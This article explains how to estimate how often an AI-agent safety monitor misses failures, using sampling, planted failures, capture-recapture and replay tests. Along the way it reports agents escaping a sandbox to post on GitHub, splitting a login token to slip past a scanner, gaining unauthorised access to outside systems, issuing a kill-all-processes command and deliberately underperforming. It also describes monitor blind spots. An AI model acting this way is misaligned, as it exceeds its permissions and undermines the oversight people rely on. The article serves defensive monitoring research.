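Reviewers find more missed failures if they concentrate on episodes that almost triggered an alert. Suppose the monitor missed 100 failures, 80 of them among the 10,000 unflagged episodes with the highest scores. If reviewers read 3,000 episodes chosen at random, they would have a 74% chance of finding none of the 100. The table shows what they could expect to find if they instead read 2,000 high-scoring episodes and 1,000 others.

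| Unflagged episodes | Total | Missed failures | Episodes read | Failures found | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 |
| All others | 989,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 989 |

Reviewers read one in five of the high-scoring episodes, so each failure they found there counts as five. They found 16, which gives an estimate of 16 × 5 = 80 missed failures and a sensitivity of 40 out of 120, or 33%. The true sensitivity is 40 out of 140, or 29%. Without the weights, an analyst would divide 16 by 3,000, apply that rate to all the unflagged episodes, and estimate that the monitor missed about 5,300 failures.

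This method estimates the near misses well but everything else poorly. Even if a sample of 1,000 low-scoring episodes contains no failures, the full low-scoring group could still contain about 3,000, three times the limit from the plain audit. If one of the 1,000 were a failure, the estimate would jump from 80 to 1,069.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in importance sampling, which also relies on reweighting. Where the samples covered the failures worst, the estimates were far below the directly counted rate, or far above it when one rare failure dominated the result. Plain sampling with the same number of labelled cases usually found no failures.

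High scores also help reviewers find only failures that the monitor at least partly recognises. If an agent misbehaves in a way that the monitor's designers never considered, the episode may get one of the lowest scores. Reviewers can look for these failures by using a signal that the monitor doesn't use to choose episodes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others.

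In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to remove cells or whole rows. It wrote one that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained. A reviewer reading only the macro could easily have missed the problem.

But doubling the failure rate doesn't reduce the work of an audit much. In the example above, the high-scoring episodes were about 400 times as likely to contain a failure as the others. Users' reactions are also less useful for agents that work alone for hours, because the user may never see the step that went wrong.

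### Testing with known failures

A company can feed the monitor 100 known failures instead of searching 300,000 records for rare ones. If the monitor flags 90 of them, its estimated sensitivity to that kind of failure is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 95%.

But the result applies only to failures like the planted ones. If half of the real failures resemble them and the monitor catches 10% of the other half, its overall sensitivity is 50%. Planted failures may also be unusually easy to spot, because whoever writes them wants examples that are clearly wrong.

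Testing a monitor on several kinds of failure helps, but the company also needs to know how common each kind is. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on safety and permission violations, on sycophancy and bias, and on specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of permission violations and 50% of specification gaming. If nine in ten real failures are permission violations and the rest are specification gaming, it misses about 10% of failures overall. If the proportions are reversed, it misses about 46%. The company can't take these proportions from the monitor's own alerts, because the monitor catches one kind much more often than the other.

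Recorded incidents are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only those that somebody noticed. If the monitor found them, retesting it on them provides almost no information about what it misses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that could be checked against known cases. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

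Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a search that found only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may be easier for the search to find than incidents that arose in other ways. Claude read only about 2% of the transcripts, so the result also depends on whether the initial scan picked out the right ones.

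The fourth incident also shows that a monitor's sensitivity on the episodes it reads can differ from its sensitivity on all episodes. A perfect monitor that receives only 75% of a company's failures has an overall sensitivity of 75%. Auditing the 141,000 transcripts again could not have uncovered an incident that wasn't among them.

### Estimating the total from two sources

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They might catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 50. If 10 of the 50 are marked, about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, so the lake contains about 500. This is called *capture-recapture*, and its formula is

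N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found each time, m is the number found both times, and N is the estimated total.

A company can use its monitor and its staff in place of the two catches. Suppose the monitor finds 40 failures, staff independently report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. Together they have found 50 different failures, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The monitor found half of the failures staff reported, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 50%.

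If staff instead report 10 failures and all 10 are among the monitor's 40, the estimate is 40 × 10 / 10 = 40, so the monitor appears to have missed nothing. Even if the formula's assumptions hold, 10 reports are too few to be sure of this, because a monitor that catches 74% of failures would catch all 10 about 5% of the time.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes the monitor is no more likely to catch a failure that staff notice than any other failure. Suppose there are really 400 failures, of which 40 are conspicuous. The monitor catches only the 40 conspicuous ones, and staff notice 10 of those and no others. The company gets the same figures, 40, 10 and 10, although the monitor's sensitivity is only 10%.

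OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged every incident employees reported. Employees are likely to notice an agent uploading a file to a public website, but much less likely to notice one that quietly skips a test. The monitor may catch quiet failures too, but its agreement with employees' reports can't show that it does.

The estimate can also be too high. If a monitor stops an agent as soon as it flags a failure, staff may see no need to report that failure. Their reports would then consist mostly of failures that the monitor missed. If only 2 of 10 reports matched the 40 failures the monitor flagged, the formula would give a total of 200, which could be far more than the true number.

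Companies can reduce the bias by pairing sources that rely on different evidence, such as a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and a program that compares files before and after the work. They can also estimate obvious and hidden failures separately, if they have enough of each. A random audit avoids the bias because reviewers read episodes chosen by chance. But if they read 3,000 of a million episodes, they should expect to find fewer than one of every 300 failures, which is the original difficulty again.

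### How OpenAI checks its monitor

OpenAI has used replay to test new safeguards against past failures. In July 2026, it reported that it had recreated a small set of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the safeguards in place, before restoring access to the paused model. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

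The agent may not misbehave again in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a company replays 20 incidents, the agent misbehaves in 12, and the monitor flags 9 of those. The monitor's sensitivity is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Dividing by all 20 would give 45%, which is wrong because it counts the 8 replays without misbehavior as misses. Counting all 11 unflagged replays as successes would also be wrong, because the agent misbehaved in 3 of them. Someone has to read every replay to find out whether the agent misbehaved.

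By October, OpenAI was combining tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks with red-teaming and audits of its current internal traffic. These methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Simulated attacks can include failures that have not yet happened, audits show what agents are doing now, and red-teamers can discover a weakness that nobody thought to include in a test. But one successful attempt to get past a monitor proves that a gap exists without showing how often ordinary agents will get through it, and a red team that fails may not have tried the right approach.

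Averaging such results into a single sensitivity figure would be a mistake. If a monitor catches 95% of recorded incidents and 60% of simulated attacks, the average depends mostly on how many of each the testers chose. A developer learns more by keeping the figures separate and investigating the missed attacks.

### What counts as a missed failure?

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise failures and agree on how to classify them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the AI security company NeuralTrust, defines severity level 3 as covering actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". One of the examples is deleting cloud data without approval. Reviewers may still disagree about what a particular user would have expected.

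One of the misses that OpenAI judged low-severity in its July replays was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before running. Reviewers could call this harmless or serious, depending on whether they consider only the outcome or also what the agent tried to do.

Such choices can greatly change a monitor's measured sensitivity. If it catches 40 of 50 clear failures and 5 of 50 borderline ones, its sensitivity is 80% counting only the clear failures and 45% counting both kinds. A developer can report both figures. They can also have two people label each record independently, which at least shows how much the figures depend on the reviewer.

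After publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to explain the difference between *metagaming* and *oversight gaming*. OpenAI measures metagaming by looking for reasoning about grading or monitoring in the model's written thoughts. In oversight gaming, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A monitor that flagged both would appear to raise many false alarms if the labels counted only oversight gaming as a failure.

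Language models can help with labelling, but people need to check their labels. Sheahan had models score the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 7 and found that scores from newer, more capable models were closer to those of human experts. The precision figures don't carry over to real traffic, however, because the test set contained a larger share of problems. Xu (2026) reports in *The Oversight Gap* that two leading language models approved an early version of the paper's benchmark, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three of the findings.

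Xu also shows that some failures can't be identified from a single record, however carefully someone reads it. If an agent solves 40% of a set of problems, it may be doing its best or deliberately holding back. Telling these apart may require a second run under different conditions. The best possible score for a monitor that sees one record is

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's sensitivity and the share of harmless records it clears. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of good runs differ from those of bad runs. It is 0 when they are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. If TV is 0.2, no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 60%, where 50% is chance.

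Monitors can also fall far short of this limit. In Xu's tests on data leaks, nine language models averaged 60.9% in cases where TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%. Comparing repeated runs doesn't always solve the problem, because harmless runs also differ from one another. A narrow comparison missed 98.6% of leaks through routes it didn't check, while a broad one flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. The same limit applies to a human auditor who reads one record at a time, so 3,000 apparently clean episodes provide little evidence about failures of this kind.

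### When old figures stop applying

A monitor's sensitivity can fall even if nobody changes the monitor. Suppose it catches 90% of overt failures and 30% of concealed ones. With an older agent, 80 of every 100 failures are overt, so the monitor catches 78. With a newer agent, only 40 are overt, so the monitor catches 54.

The company sees 31% fewer confirmed failures and may conclude that the new agent behaves better, although both agents fail equally often. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the company still uses the old sensitivity. Ignoring false alarms, the company would estimate 54 / 0.78, or about 69 failures, when there were 100.

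New models can also fail in ways that old test cases don't contain. In one of OpenAI's tests, the long-running model didn't give up as earlier models had. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Recordings of the earlier models' work would probably have contained few examples of this kind of persistence to test a monitor on.

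Changes in how people use an agent have a similar effect. If Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of ambiguous cases and 5% of clear ones, its overall miss rate for a team would rise from about 13% to 43% when the share of ambiguous cases rose from 10% to 50%.

Developers should record which model, users and months each sensitivity figure covers, and repeat the audits and planted tests after each major release. They should also withhold some test cases from the people who improve the monitor. Otherwise, the score may rise only because they have tuned the monitor to those cases.
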